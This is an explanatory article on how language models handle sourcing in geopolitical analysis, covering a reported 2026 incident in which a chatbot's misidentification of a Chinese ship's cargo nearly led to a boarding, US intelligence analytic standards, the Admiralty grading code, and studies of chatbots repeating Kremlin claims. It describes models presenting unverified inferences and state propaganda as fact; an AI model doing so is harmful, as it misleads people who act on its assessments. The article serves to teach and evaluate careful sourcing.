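# Getting language models to cite sources and separate fact from assumption in geopolitical analysis

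## What a well-sourced geopolitical assessment contains

A geopolitical assessment is a written analysis of how states act towards one another. It covers what has happened in a war, a sanctions dispute or a rivalry, why it happened, and what may follow. Intelligence agencies, foreign ministries, banks and newspapers have long produced such assessments. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce them too, often by searching the web or a private archive and writing up the results with links. A well-sourced assessment shows where each statement comes from and whether it records something that happened or something the writer worked out, because readers who mean to act on it need to know both.

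### The Chinese ship report

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that an intelligence assessment had nearly led to military action. That spring, during the war between the United States and Iran, a report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Officials then examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had prepared it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the material on board. They called off the operation.

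How the error spread matters more here than the near miss itself. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at a special operations command had some intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot's answer combined public material with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and gave the wrong identification. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

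That second use of AI added no evidence, but it made the finding look like a document that, according to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are accustomed to treating as reliable. A chatbot's inference from a cargo list and some intercepts now appeared in the same format as ordinary intelligence reports. The report remains secret, so outsiders can't tell what caveats it carried, if any. But officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they went back to examine the basis for the finding, with the aircraft already in the air.

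Much about the incident is unknown. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, which AI tool the analyst used, or whether that tool was a commercial product or built for the government. CNN did not specify where the ship was bound, and it based its account on four anonymous sources, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is also unclear what checks anyone applied before the report reached the people preparing the boarding, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe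 of US military AI failures* points out that the material they released does not independently establish that the failure happened.

The story also changed as other outlets repeated it. In most versions, the chatbot itself drew on secret government material, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied the secret material, so the accounts differ on whether the tool had access to classified databases. NDTV and Ynetnews attribute the two quotations that made the headlines, "entirely false" and "almost started a war", to one source, while The Indian Express attributes them to two. Engadget described a planned boarding as a near attack. TechRadar wrote in its headline that the false report had put "nuclear arms" on the ship, but CNN described the report as referring to components of a weapons programme. A model that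 wrote "nuclear arms" and cited TechRadar would be wrong, even though its link worked and led to a relevant page.

### Four kinds of statement

Sorting the statements in an assessment into four kinds makes it easier to identify exactly what went wrong in such a case. The table uses invented examples about a ship whose manifest is public.

| Kind | Definition | Example | What a citation can settle |
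|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | A statement about what is or was the case that a cited source can bear out | "The manifest lists forty vacuum pumps." | The statement itself |
| Attributed claim | A statement given as what a named party says, without vouching for its truth | "The shipping company says the pumps are for a fertiliser plant." | That the company said so |
| Assumption | Something taken as true without evidence, or to fill a gap in it, on which a conclusion depends | "The manifest is complete and accurate." | Nothing, so long as it remains an assumption |
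| Judgment | A conclusion the analyst or model infers from facts and assumptions | "The pumps are probably meant for uranium enrichment." | The facts underneath it, and no more |

Small changes of wording can move a sentence from one row to another. "The manifest lists forty vacuum pumps" is a reported fact that can be checked against the manifest. "The ship carries forty vacuum pumps" also needs the assumption in the third row, because manifests can be wrong or forged. A writer who cites only the manifest for the second sentence leaves that assumption unstated, probably without noticing. Language models routinely compress and paraphrase, so they have many chances to make this mistake.

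A citation to a company's press release proves that the company made a claim, but not that the claim is true. If the writer drops the words "the company says", the citation still leads to a passage containing the claim, but the assessment now presents it as fact when nobody has checked it. A writer who puts "according to" in front of everything makes the opposite mistake, committing to nothing and leaving readers to decide alone which parties to believe. Where a disinterested record exists, such as a treaty text or a satellite image with a known date, the writer should state the fact and cite the record.

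An assumption can become a reported fact once someone checks it. If a port inspector opens the containers and counts the pumps, the manifest's accuracy is no longer an assumption, at least for the pumps, and an analyst can cite the inspection report for it. Until then, a citation can show at most that other people make the same assumption.

Judgments cause the most trouble because a link after a judgment looks the same as a link after a fact. If a think tank has published the view that the pumps are for enrichment, a model may cite it, but the citation supports only the attributed claim that the think tank holds this view. To evaluate the judgment itself, the reader needs to see the facts and assumptions behind it and how it follows from them.

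The same words can become a different kind of claim when another author repeats them. The statement that the Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme was a judgment when the chatbot produced it, but officers who received it in a standard report could easily take it for a reported fact. In CNN's story it is an attributed claim, which CNN's sources call false. Descriptions of the incident itself have begun to change in a similar way. The senators kept the attribution by writing of "potential AI-hallucination" and of a public report. In a later letter to the president, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the episode as an example of AI misuse that "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. As far as anyone has shown, the public evidence had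 not grown in the meantime.

A cited passage supports a statement if it backs the statement up, which a reader can check by opening the page. The model relied on the source only if the source shaped its answer. A reader can't check reliance by opening the page, because a model can reach a conclusion from its training data and then cite a page that happens to agree.

### The standard before language models

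Intelligence services had to deal with inferences that weren't labeled as such long before chatbots, and the United States has written rules about it. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources of intelligence. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", meaning analysts' working methods.

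Those nine standards require an analyst to describe the quality and credibility of the sources, express and explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, consider alternatives, show why the analysis matters to its customer, argue clearly and logically, explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier products, make accurate judgments, and use graphics where they help. For expressing uncertainty, the directive supplies a fixed scale of likelihood terms. Under the third standard, which bears most directly on language models, a good product "properly distinguishes between underlying intelligence information and analysts' assumptions and judgments."

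The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on the underlying information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain what would happen to the judgment if the assumption proved wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, which are observable developments that would change the judgment if detected.

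In the example of the invented ship, the analyst would write that the judgment about enrichment depends on the manifest being accurate and on the fertiliser plant being a cover story. The analyst would add that the judgment fails if the plant exists and has ordered pumps of this type, and that a purchase order from the plant would be evidence of this. This detail, which the label "assumption" alone would not provide, lets a reader disagree with a particular point instead of having to accept or reject a bare conclusion with a link.

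The directive has three categories, one fewer than the table above, because it has no separate category for attributed claims. A foreign minister's statement and a satellite photograph both count as underlying information. To account for the difference, the first tradecraft standard says analysts should describe what affects a source's credibility, including its access, motives, possible bias and the chance that someone is using it to deceive. That suits analysts, who routinely grade their sources. The fourth category is useful for text from a language model because the correction checkers make most often is restoring a missing "the ministry says", and the fault is easier to find when it has a name.

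Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite their sources and add source descriptors, short notes on what makes a source strong or weak. Directive 203 also strongly encourages a source summary statement, a brief overall account of the evidence that identifies which sources the main judgments depend on. Most citations in chatbot answers consist of a link and perhaps a page title, with nothing like a descriptor, so a ministry's press office and an independent monitor look alike.

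According to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, the directive applies only to "covered" products, which each agency designates in consultation with ODNI. A report like the one on the Chinese ship may therefore fall outside the directive.

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists Directives 203 and 206 as current. The present version of Directive 203 dates from 2 January 2015, and that of Directive 206 from later the same month. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official history, the first version of the analytic standards appeared in 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence approved them again in June 2023. The amendments to Directive 203 since 2015 are technical. One made the ombuds for analysis, who deals with concerns about objectivity and tradecraft, an independent post within ODNI. The latest requires the heads of agencies to ensure that analysts receive annual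 training on the standards. Neither amendment lists changing the nine tradecraft standards as a purpose, and neither mentions AI.

ICS 206-01, a supplementary standard one level below the directives, deals with open sources: public information, commercially purchased data, and the intelligence analysts produce from them. Pangea Research describes it as the only standard in this family written specifically for such material. It dates from 2017, and ODNI revised it substantially in 2024. Unlike Directives 203 and 206, it covers how to cite a social media post and how to document the use of an AI tool. However, its subject is open-source work, and the chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship mixed open sources with secret intercepts.

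On paper, these rules would have stopped the ship report at several points. An analyst who described the method would have disclosed the chatbot. One who separated information from judgment would have had to ask which source identified the cargo, and would have found that none did, if CNN's account is right. One who looked for alternatives would have considered that the shipment might be ordinary. Senators Warner, Reed and Coons argue similarly in their letter, as quoted by Gulf News, that "strong tradecraft standards" should keep AI-generated errors out of any intelligence that agencies circulate.

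The rules may not be enough, partly because people may not follow them in practice. Different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different orders, and no single set of standards governs how they verify the output, according to experts whom Hindustan Times cites from CNN's report. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's version of the story, *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, adds that officials describe pressure to write faster, and that several sources think younger analysts in particular trust the tools too readily. Adherence needed oversight before chatbots too. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined how far the armed services' intelligence centres and US Cyber Command had trained their staff on Directive 203 and put it into practice. It is also difficult for people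 to rate products against the directive consistently.

The other, deeper reason is that the third tradecraft standard assumes the author knows which sentences are inference. A human analyst who has worked from a manifest to a conclusion can usually say which parts came from the manifest and which were inferred. An analyst who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not know, because facts and inferences sound the same in it. If the model doesn't mark the difference as it writes, someone else has to reconstruct it from the sources, which takes about as much work as redoing the analysis and so cancels out the time the chatbot saved.

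### Why geopolitics is a hard case

Careful sourcing is unusually hard in geopolitics because nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge has a stake in what others believe. In March 2026 the White House disputed a CNN report about whether the administration had planned for Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil leaves. The White House's *CNN Is Lying to Undermine Operation Epic Fury’s Crushing Success* (2026) relies on statements by senators. Tom Cotton, a member of the president's party, says that the United States has planned for such a move for decades. Tim Sheehy, from the same party, says that he received a classified briefing and that the report is "categorically false".

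A model could cite this page for the claim that Sheehy denies the report, but not for the claim that the administration had a plan, because the evidence for the plan is a briefing that readers cannot see. Cotton's remark about decades of American planning supports even less than it seems to, because one particular administration could still have neglected to plan. CNN's report has the same weakness as the briefing because, according to Cotton, it came from a leak. Readers cannot check the evidence behind either account, so a citation can only show them what each side claimed.

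Secrecy also makes reports hard to confirm independently, as the ship story shows. A search on the incident returns pages from India, Israel, Romania, the United States and the Gulf, but they all rely on CNN and its four anonymous sources. A model that counted each page as a separate source would treat the story as far better confirmed than it is. In most fields, a second or third report adds evidence because someone has checked again. Here nobody outside the government can check, so the extra pages only spread the story and introduce some errors, such as the "nuclear arms" headline.

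Events also change faster than web pages are updated. Early in the Iran war, The Debrief catalogued online misinformation and rumours, including a false claim that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, accompanied by AI-generated and misleading images, and rumours that an American F-15E fighter had come down over Iran, which the Pentagon denied. A model that searches on such a day collects both rumours and denials, and a page that is right in the morning can be out of date by the evening. Old data is dangerous for the same reason. The senators' letter refers to public reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike at Minab, in Iran. If those reports are right, the data may well have been accurate once. Readers can't detect this kind of error from an undated citation, and a date helps only those who know what has happened since.

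Readers of these assessments usually most want to know what a government intends or will do next, and no source can report that as a fact. Even the sentence about the Chinese ship was partly a claim about intent. Physical evidence and paperwork can identify a material, but calling it a component of a weapons programme is a claim about what somebody means to do with it, and many industrial goods have both peaceful and military uses. A perfect manifest would have established what the material was, but not its intended use.

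The same holds for the best-known quotation in the story, "It almost started a war", which is a judgment about something that did not happen. It depends on assumptions about what the boarding party would have done and how the crew and Beijing would have responded, but the source gives none of these assumptions in the published quotations. A model summarising the incident can attribute the remark to the source and cite CNN. If it says without attribution that the report nearly caused a war, it should also state the assumptions behind that judgment.

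## Choosing sources and reporting claims that governments dispute

In the summer of 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry announced that its troops had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. The troops had not taken the village, according to the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). When researchers asked two chatbots whether the announcement was true, Mistral Large replied that Russia had taken control of the village, citing the ministry without any caveat. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and said that every report it could find came from Sputnik and TASS, two Russian state outlets quoting the ministry. It also said it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or from independent groups that map the front.

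Both answers named a source, and it was the same one. Mistral's went wrong by turning an attributed claim into a reported fact.

### From the announcement to the attributed claim

A writer or language model can guard against this mistake by looking for the primary document, checking who controls the outlet, tracing repeated stories to their origin, and attributing any claim that is still disputed to whoever makes it.

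A primary document is the record that a news story is about, such as a treaty, a court ruling, a sanctions order or a ministry's own statement. News reports paraphrase these records and often lose the definitions that make figures comparable. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, gives an example. When FDD's researchers asked which parts of Gaza the Israeli military controlled, ChatGPT answered "more than 50%" and linked to two pages that gave 70 and 81 percent. FDD blames the gap on the choice of outlets. But the three figures may measure different things. ChatGPT wrote of military occupation and buffer zones, the first page was about "no-go zones", and the second combined militarised zones with land under displacement orders. To check, a writer would need the displacement orders and the maps that define the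 zones.

A government's statement is also a primary document, but, like a company's press release, only for what its author says.

The second step is to check whether the outlet is state-controlled, meaning that a government directs its editorial line and does not merely fund it. Asking the model is unreliable. FDD gave several models the list of all outlets cited in its study and asked which were aligned with a state. Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency, and it added Cuba's Prensa Latina, which wasn't on the list. It is safer to give the model a human-compiled table of outlets and their owners.

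Tracing a claim to its original source takes longer, and even careful writers skip it. To explain why chatbots cite so much state media, FDD states that 71 percent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their content. The figure comes from BuzzStream, a public relations firm. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* reports BuzzStream's finding that 71 percent of 100 leading American and British sites block at least one retrieval bot, a program that fetches pages to answer a live question. Of the 100 sites, 49 percent block the bot behind ChatGPT's live search, 17 percent block Perplexity's, and 14 percent block every AI bot in the study, so a site counted in the 71 percent may still be open to ChatGPT. The sites also block bots through a file of requests that a bot can ignore. FDD's explanation may still be right, but the 71 percent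 figure supports it less than FDD's memo suggests.

That distortion was presumably accidental, but other chains exist to hide where a story began. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels as if it were local news. CheckFirst, a research company, collected Wikipedia articles that linked to these sites and found that contributors had steadily used them as sources, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). In FDD's study, chatbots cited Wikipedia more than any other source, for 80 percent of the questions. So a model can cite a Wikipedia article that cites a Pravda page that copied RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and the reader sees only Wikipedia. The writer should trace each claim back to a witness, a document or an official, and then count these origins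 instead of the pages that repeat them. Claude did this when it noticed that all its reports on Volnoye led to one ministry.

Writers should attribute claims that remain contested, and "according to Russia" is not enough. The attribution should include the speaker, the date, whether anyone with independent access has confirmed or denied the claim, and where the writer looked. Claude's answer included all of this. It also used the ministry's verb, "liberated", only when reporting the ministry's statement, so readers could recognise it as the ministry's word.

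Some claims that governments dispute are nevertheless settled. The Kremlin has promoted the story that the massacre of civilians at Bucha was staged, and Euronews (2026) reports that story as a false narrative. An assessment can therefore state the massacre as fact and needs to attribute only the denial. Presenting the two as competing claims would mislead readers as badly as Mistral did.

### Grading the source and the information separately

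Intelligence services record this kind of weighing with the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. The code is named after the department that once ran the British navy, and NATO forces still use it.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
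| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The bottom row is separate from the scale above it. An F goes to a source with no track record, which may turn out to be excellent, and a 6 goes to information that the analyst cannot assess.

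An analyst sets the two grades independently, because reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones often tell the truth. The letter depends on the source's past record and access, while the number depends on whether the information fits what else is known and whether someone else has confirmed it. For Volnoye, an analyst who has seen the ministry announce captures too early might grade the claim D3, or D6 if there is nothing to compare it with. Reports in TASS and Sputnik would not improve the number to 1, since they repeat the same announcement. Drone footage of Russian troops in the village would improve it, but the ministry's letter would stay at D.

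The same source can also deserve different letters on different subjects. A defence ministry is about as reliable as a source can be on the text of its own decrees, but much less reliable on enemy losses. Most ready-made lists give each outlet a single fixed grade, so they are only a rough guide.

A model can apply the code if instructed to give both grades and a short reason for each. The reasons matter more than the grades because a reader can check, for example, whether three earlier announcements from the same ministry proved premature. A grade such as "D3" conveys little by itself, and two analysts may disagree about what "usually" means. The model should present the grades as judgments.

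### What counts as a failure

Two studies published in 2026 reported alarming percentages for how often chatbots pass on state propaganda. The studies measured different things, and neither percentage shows how often the chatbots were wrong.

In October and November 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 roughly 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension between China and Taiwan. For each conflict, the researchers wrote 20 questions, some on the day's news, some on history and some asking for analysis. They worded each question in one neutral and two slanted ways. Every prompt ended with the instruction "Cite your sources." State-aligned media appeared in 57 percent of the responses.

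FDD counted every response that cited such an outlet, so one that cited TASS for a Russian minister's words counted the same as one that repeated a TASS casualty figure as fact. The measure still shows where chatbots send their readers, and some of the details are hard to excuse. When asked neutrally for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 Google results for the same question.

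The Global Disinformation Index examined the text of models' answers to questions about data voids, which are subjects with so few independent pages that a search returns mostly pages from parties with a stake in them. Its researchers chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Of 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent and Mistral in 71 percent.

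"Repeated" includes answers that attributed the claim, warned about it or contradicted it, so Claude's careful answer on Volnoye counts toward the 70 percent. The breakdown is more useful than that total. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 percent and flagged or contradicted it in 20 percent, while Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and flagged or contradicted it in 60 percent. Across all 128 answers, Mistral presented a contested or false claim as true about 34 percent of the time and Claude about 20 percent. Those rates are still bad, and presenting such a claim as true is the error that matters most to someone writing an assessment.

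The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, its replies ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to reporting the capture as settled fact. One good answer from a model is therefore weak evidence that it handles such questions well.

The two ways of counting can rank models in opposite orders. Claude read all the main Russian state sources, while the researchers never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik. A count of outlets would therefore make Claude look worse, but Mistral more often stated the Kremlin's claims as fact. Counting links also misses some sources, because Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations. The researchers had to read those answers to learn which sources it had used.

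A smaller, peer-reviewed study found a much lower rate. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 responses. Only 5 percent supported a false claim. Thirty-four responses (8 percent) linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support the claim. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

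| Study | Questions | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD | Three well-covered conflicts | Any citation of a state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Data voids only | Any repetition of a contested or false claim | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Global Disinformation Index | Data voids only | Claim presented as true (calculated from its figures) | About 20% and 34% |
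| Alyukov and colleagues | Known disinformation, both broad and obscure | Support for a false claim | 5% |

Much of the difference between the last two rows probably comes from the choice of questions, though the models and dates differ as well. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, the Pravda links came almost entirely from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had never covered. They argue that disinformation gets through only when a user asks something very specific about a neglected subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. Ordinary users seldom ask such questions, but analysts regularly ask about a single village or shipment, which is the kind of detail likely to fall in a data void.

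The researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that Russia is "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories for them to absorb. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may aim such efforts at data voids. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of grooming and think a shortage of good pages explains most of what they saw, but they accept that somebody can create a void on purpose. The cause matters a great deal for public policy, but the remedy for someone checking a claim about Volnoye is the same either way.

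A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language suggests that web search causes much of the problem. It tested 60 models without web access on 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model also scored the answers, though human experts checked its scores. If the ranking holds, even the model family that best resists familiar propaganda from memory can repeat an obscure claim in most of its answers when a search returns nothing else.

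Data voids can also mislead the people who study them. The Global Disinformation Index writes that no mainstream outlet covered the capture of Volnoye because it didn't happen. That may well be true, but mainstream outlets also ignore many villages that do change hands. The lack of a report from groups that map the front village by village is better evidence. One of Mistral's eight answers used such evidence, noting that the Institute for the Study of War had not listed Volnoye among Russia's recent gains.

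### Al Jazeera and the difference between funding and control

The 57 percent in the FDD study depends heavily on the decision to class Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, as state-aligned. Al Jazeera was the third most cited source after Wikipedia and Congress.gov, and by FDD's count it came up 52 percent of the time. FDD classes it this way because the Qatari government provides most of its money, members of the ruling family run it, and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberties, calls Qatar's media environment "Not Free". The BBC also depends on public money, but FDD does not class it as state-aligned, because it keeps its editorial freedom.

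"State-aligned" is a broad category. FDD applies it both to China Daily, a newspaper that belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department, and to Al Mayadeen, which it describes as a mouthpiece for Hezbollah, a Lebanese party and armed group. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower standard used by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Under that standard, an outlet is state-controlled if its editorial independence is compromised. RT and the Chinese outlets CGTN and Xinhua count as state-controlled. The BBC, Deutsche Welle and the American broadcasters NPR and PBS do not, because they edit independently even though they receive state money. The paper does not mention Al Jazeera.

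People dispute whether Al Jazeera should be grouped with RT or with the BBC. Funding and family ties show that Qatar's rulers could direct its coverage, and a poor press-freedom rating makes it more likely that they do. But this evidence doesn't show how an editor in Doha handles a story about Taiwan. Defenders can point to the outlet's reporting from places where other broadcasters have few staff, and critics can answer that editors don't need daily instructions to know what the owner wants.

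An assessment can usually avoid settling the question. The writer can state who funds and runs the outlet, which both sides accept, and consider whether Qatar has a stake in the particular story. Qatar has mediated between Israel and Hamas, so it has an obvious stake in reports on the ceasefire talks and a much smaller one in a report on a Taiwanese election. Readers who distrust the outlet altogether can then discount it.

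Some of FDD's findings hold under either definition. Chatbots cited Pravda and TASS for 20 percent of FDD's neutral questions about Ukraine, and China Daily for 20 percent of its questions about Taiwan. These are the better numbers to quote for how often chatbots cite state-controlled outlets.

### Excluding outlets or labelling them

A writer who knows which outlets a state controls can either keep them out of the search results with an exclusion list or include them and label each one with the state that controls it.

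The Global Disinformation Index tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the listed sites appeared in 30 answers without the list and in one with it. The list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the claim, which was 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but if the sites had been the main reason Claude accepted false claims, removing nearly all of them should have visibly helped. The organisation still recommends exclusion lists as a partial solution. It has an interest in doing so, because it describes its own list of high-risk news sites as its core output.

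One likely weakness of such lists is that the same stories can appear on other sites. ISD's Melanie Smith explains in GlobeNewswire's *The consequences are extremely serious* (2026) that anyone can repackage information "at basically no cost". The European Union's sanctions on RT and similar outlets amount to an exclusion list with legal force, but the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries blocked fewer than a quarter of ISD's attempts to reach sanctioned content, according to the same source. Nilsson-Julien (2026) wrote in July that Google's Gemini and other mainstream models had reportedly cited pro-Russian propaganda from a sanctioned outlet.

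Excluding outlets also removes evidence that an analyst needs, because what a government says is evidence about that government even when it is false. A sudden claim to a village may prepare the public for an offensive, and a change in how Chinese state media write about Taiwan may be the first public sign of a change in policy. Without Russian outlets, Claude could not have told the user what the ministry had claimed, or that every report led back to it. A user who had seen the claim elsewhere would have learned only that the chatbot had no information about it. Exclusion lists also remove true reports, and readers don't see how cases like Al Jazeera's were decided.

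Labelling keeps the evidence but has drawbacks. It relies on the same classifications as exclusion, and on readers noticing the label. It also repeats the false claim, and the next person to summarise the text may drop the attribution, as happened with the ship report. FDD found that the state-aligned articles behind neutral answers were often more extreme than the answers themselves, so readers who follow the links often see more extreme propaganda than those who don't. Labels can also be too weak. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers linked to Pravda sites without endorsing the claim. Only one of them explicitly called the site a source of disinformation, and about a third treated the site's story as one side of "conflicting reports".

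For geopolitical analysis, labelling sources is a better default than excluding them, except for the Pravda sites. These copy from elsewhere, so they are never the best source, and a model loses little by excluding them as long as it can still reach the ministry or TASS. A model should keep state outlets that speak for a government, but use them only for attributed claims. FDD similarly advises AI companies to rank state-controlled media lower, especially where independent sources exist, and to label what remains.

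### An automated judge of source quality

A busy organisation's chatbots cite too many sources for people to grade them all by hand. Forum AI has built a model judge, a language model that grades the sources another model cites. Forum AI's paper provides the most detailed evidence so far on whether such grading can work.

The judge classifies each source as one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial content or informal. It then decides whether the outlet is state-controlled. A formula written by Forum AI's expert panel combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole response's sourcing. In Admiralty terms, this covers the letter, which rates the source's reliability, but not the number, which rates the information's credibility. A ministry's false announcement therefore still counts as a primary source.

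Forum AI first tested whether people could apply the standards consistently. Two experts who had not helped write the standards independently labelled about 150 sources. The company measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reached 0.83 on source type and 0.69 on state control, both above the company's minimum of 0.67. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.83, because few sources in the test were state-controlled and a handful of disagreements could change it a lot. On an earlier set of about 230 sources, the experts had reached 0.93.

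The judge then labelled the same test sources, and Forum AI compared its labels with the experts' after a senior expert had settled their disagreements. Forum AI used F1, which combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the correct labels it found, and also has a maximum of 1. The judge scored 0.81 on source type and 0.97 on state control. Both scores give more weight to common categories. If every category counts equally, they fall to 0.75 and 0.95, so the judge is somewhat weaker on the rarer categories.

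The judge could score well on state control even though the two experts agreed only moderately, because it was scored against a single settled answer for each source, including those on which the experts had disagreed. Its high score means that it reproduces this panel's final decisions, and another panel might decide some of them differently.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two judges that had no expert standards. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a short description of the task and some examples, and each agent wrote its own scale for source quality and revised it once. The first and third rows below are correlations, and the second is Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

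| Agreement with the experts | Judge with expert standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detecting bad sources | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole responses | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in a response's score (lower is better) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The second row shows the widest gap. The experts called sources "bad" if they were commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside their core competence. The two agents saw neither this definition nor any of the experts' labels, so the test was harder for them than it looks. The comparison shows that a capable model won't arrive at these standards by itself, but not how an ordinary model would do with the standards pasted into its instructions, which is what most readers would try first. Goldfarb and colleagues plan further tests to separate the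 contributions of expert input.

The correlation of 0.37 for whole responses matters more in practice. The judge is good at picking out bad sources but much weaker at ranking whole responses by the quality of their sourcing. An organisation could reasonably use it to flag citations for a person to check, but using it to decide which of two chatbots sources its answers better would be risky.

Forum AI has not yet validated its checks of factual accuracy, so a response could score highly for citing official documents while misreporting all of them. All five authors work for Forum AI, although two also hold university posts. They argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own work, but that argument also applies to a company that validates its own judge. Forum AI keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train for them. Until outsiders repeat the test, the company's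 figures are best treated as a promising claim from an interested party.

### The question's language and the model's origin

A model's answer on a disputed matter can depend on the language of the question and on where the model comes from. Good sourcing rules don't remove this bias, which arises before the model cites anything.

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested both effects on four East Asian disputes: the Dokdo or Takeshima islets, the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, the "comfort women" whom Japan forced into sexual slavery, and the heritage of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, which both Korea and China claim. The study used small models built for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, along with GPT-4. Each model answered in four languages and four formats: an open question, a request to judge as a historian, a true-or-false question,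 and a forced choice between two countries.

The format of the question changed the answers of Bllossom, the Korean model, more than the language did. On the three disputes that involve Korea, it took Korea's side in 11 of 12 forced choices across the four languages, but in only 2 of 12 answers to open questions. The other open answers were neutral, evasive or irrelevant.

The language of the question mattered more for the Chinese model, Qwen1.5. When it was asked about Goguryeo in Korean or Chinese, every answer that took a position favored China. When it was asked in Japanese or English, five answers favored Korea and one favored China. The Japanese model did not clearly favor Japan, so a model's origin does not reliably predict its bias. Neither the American model nor GPT-4 was fully neutral.

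In a separate set of 70 factual questions, the models tended to answer according to the language of the question. But those questions asked about "your country", such as "What is your country's name?", and a model that answers "Republic of Korea" to a question in Korean may only be guessing where the user is from. The disputes provide better evidence, but not much of it. Kim and Kim acknowledge that they had only four core questions, that the link between a model and a country is loose, and that the results may not carry over to newer models. Except for GPT-4, the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's leading systems.

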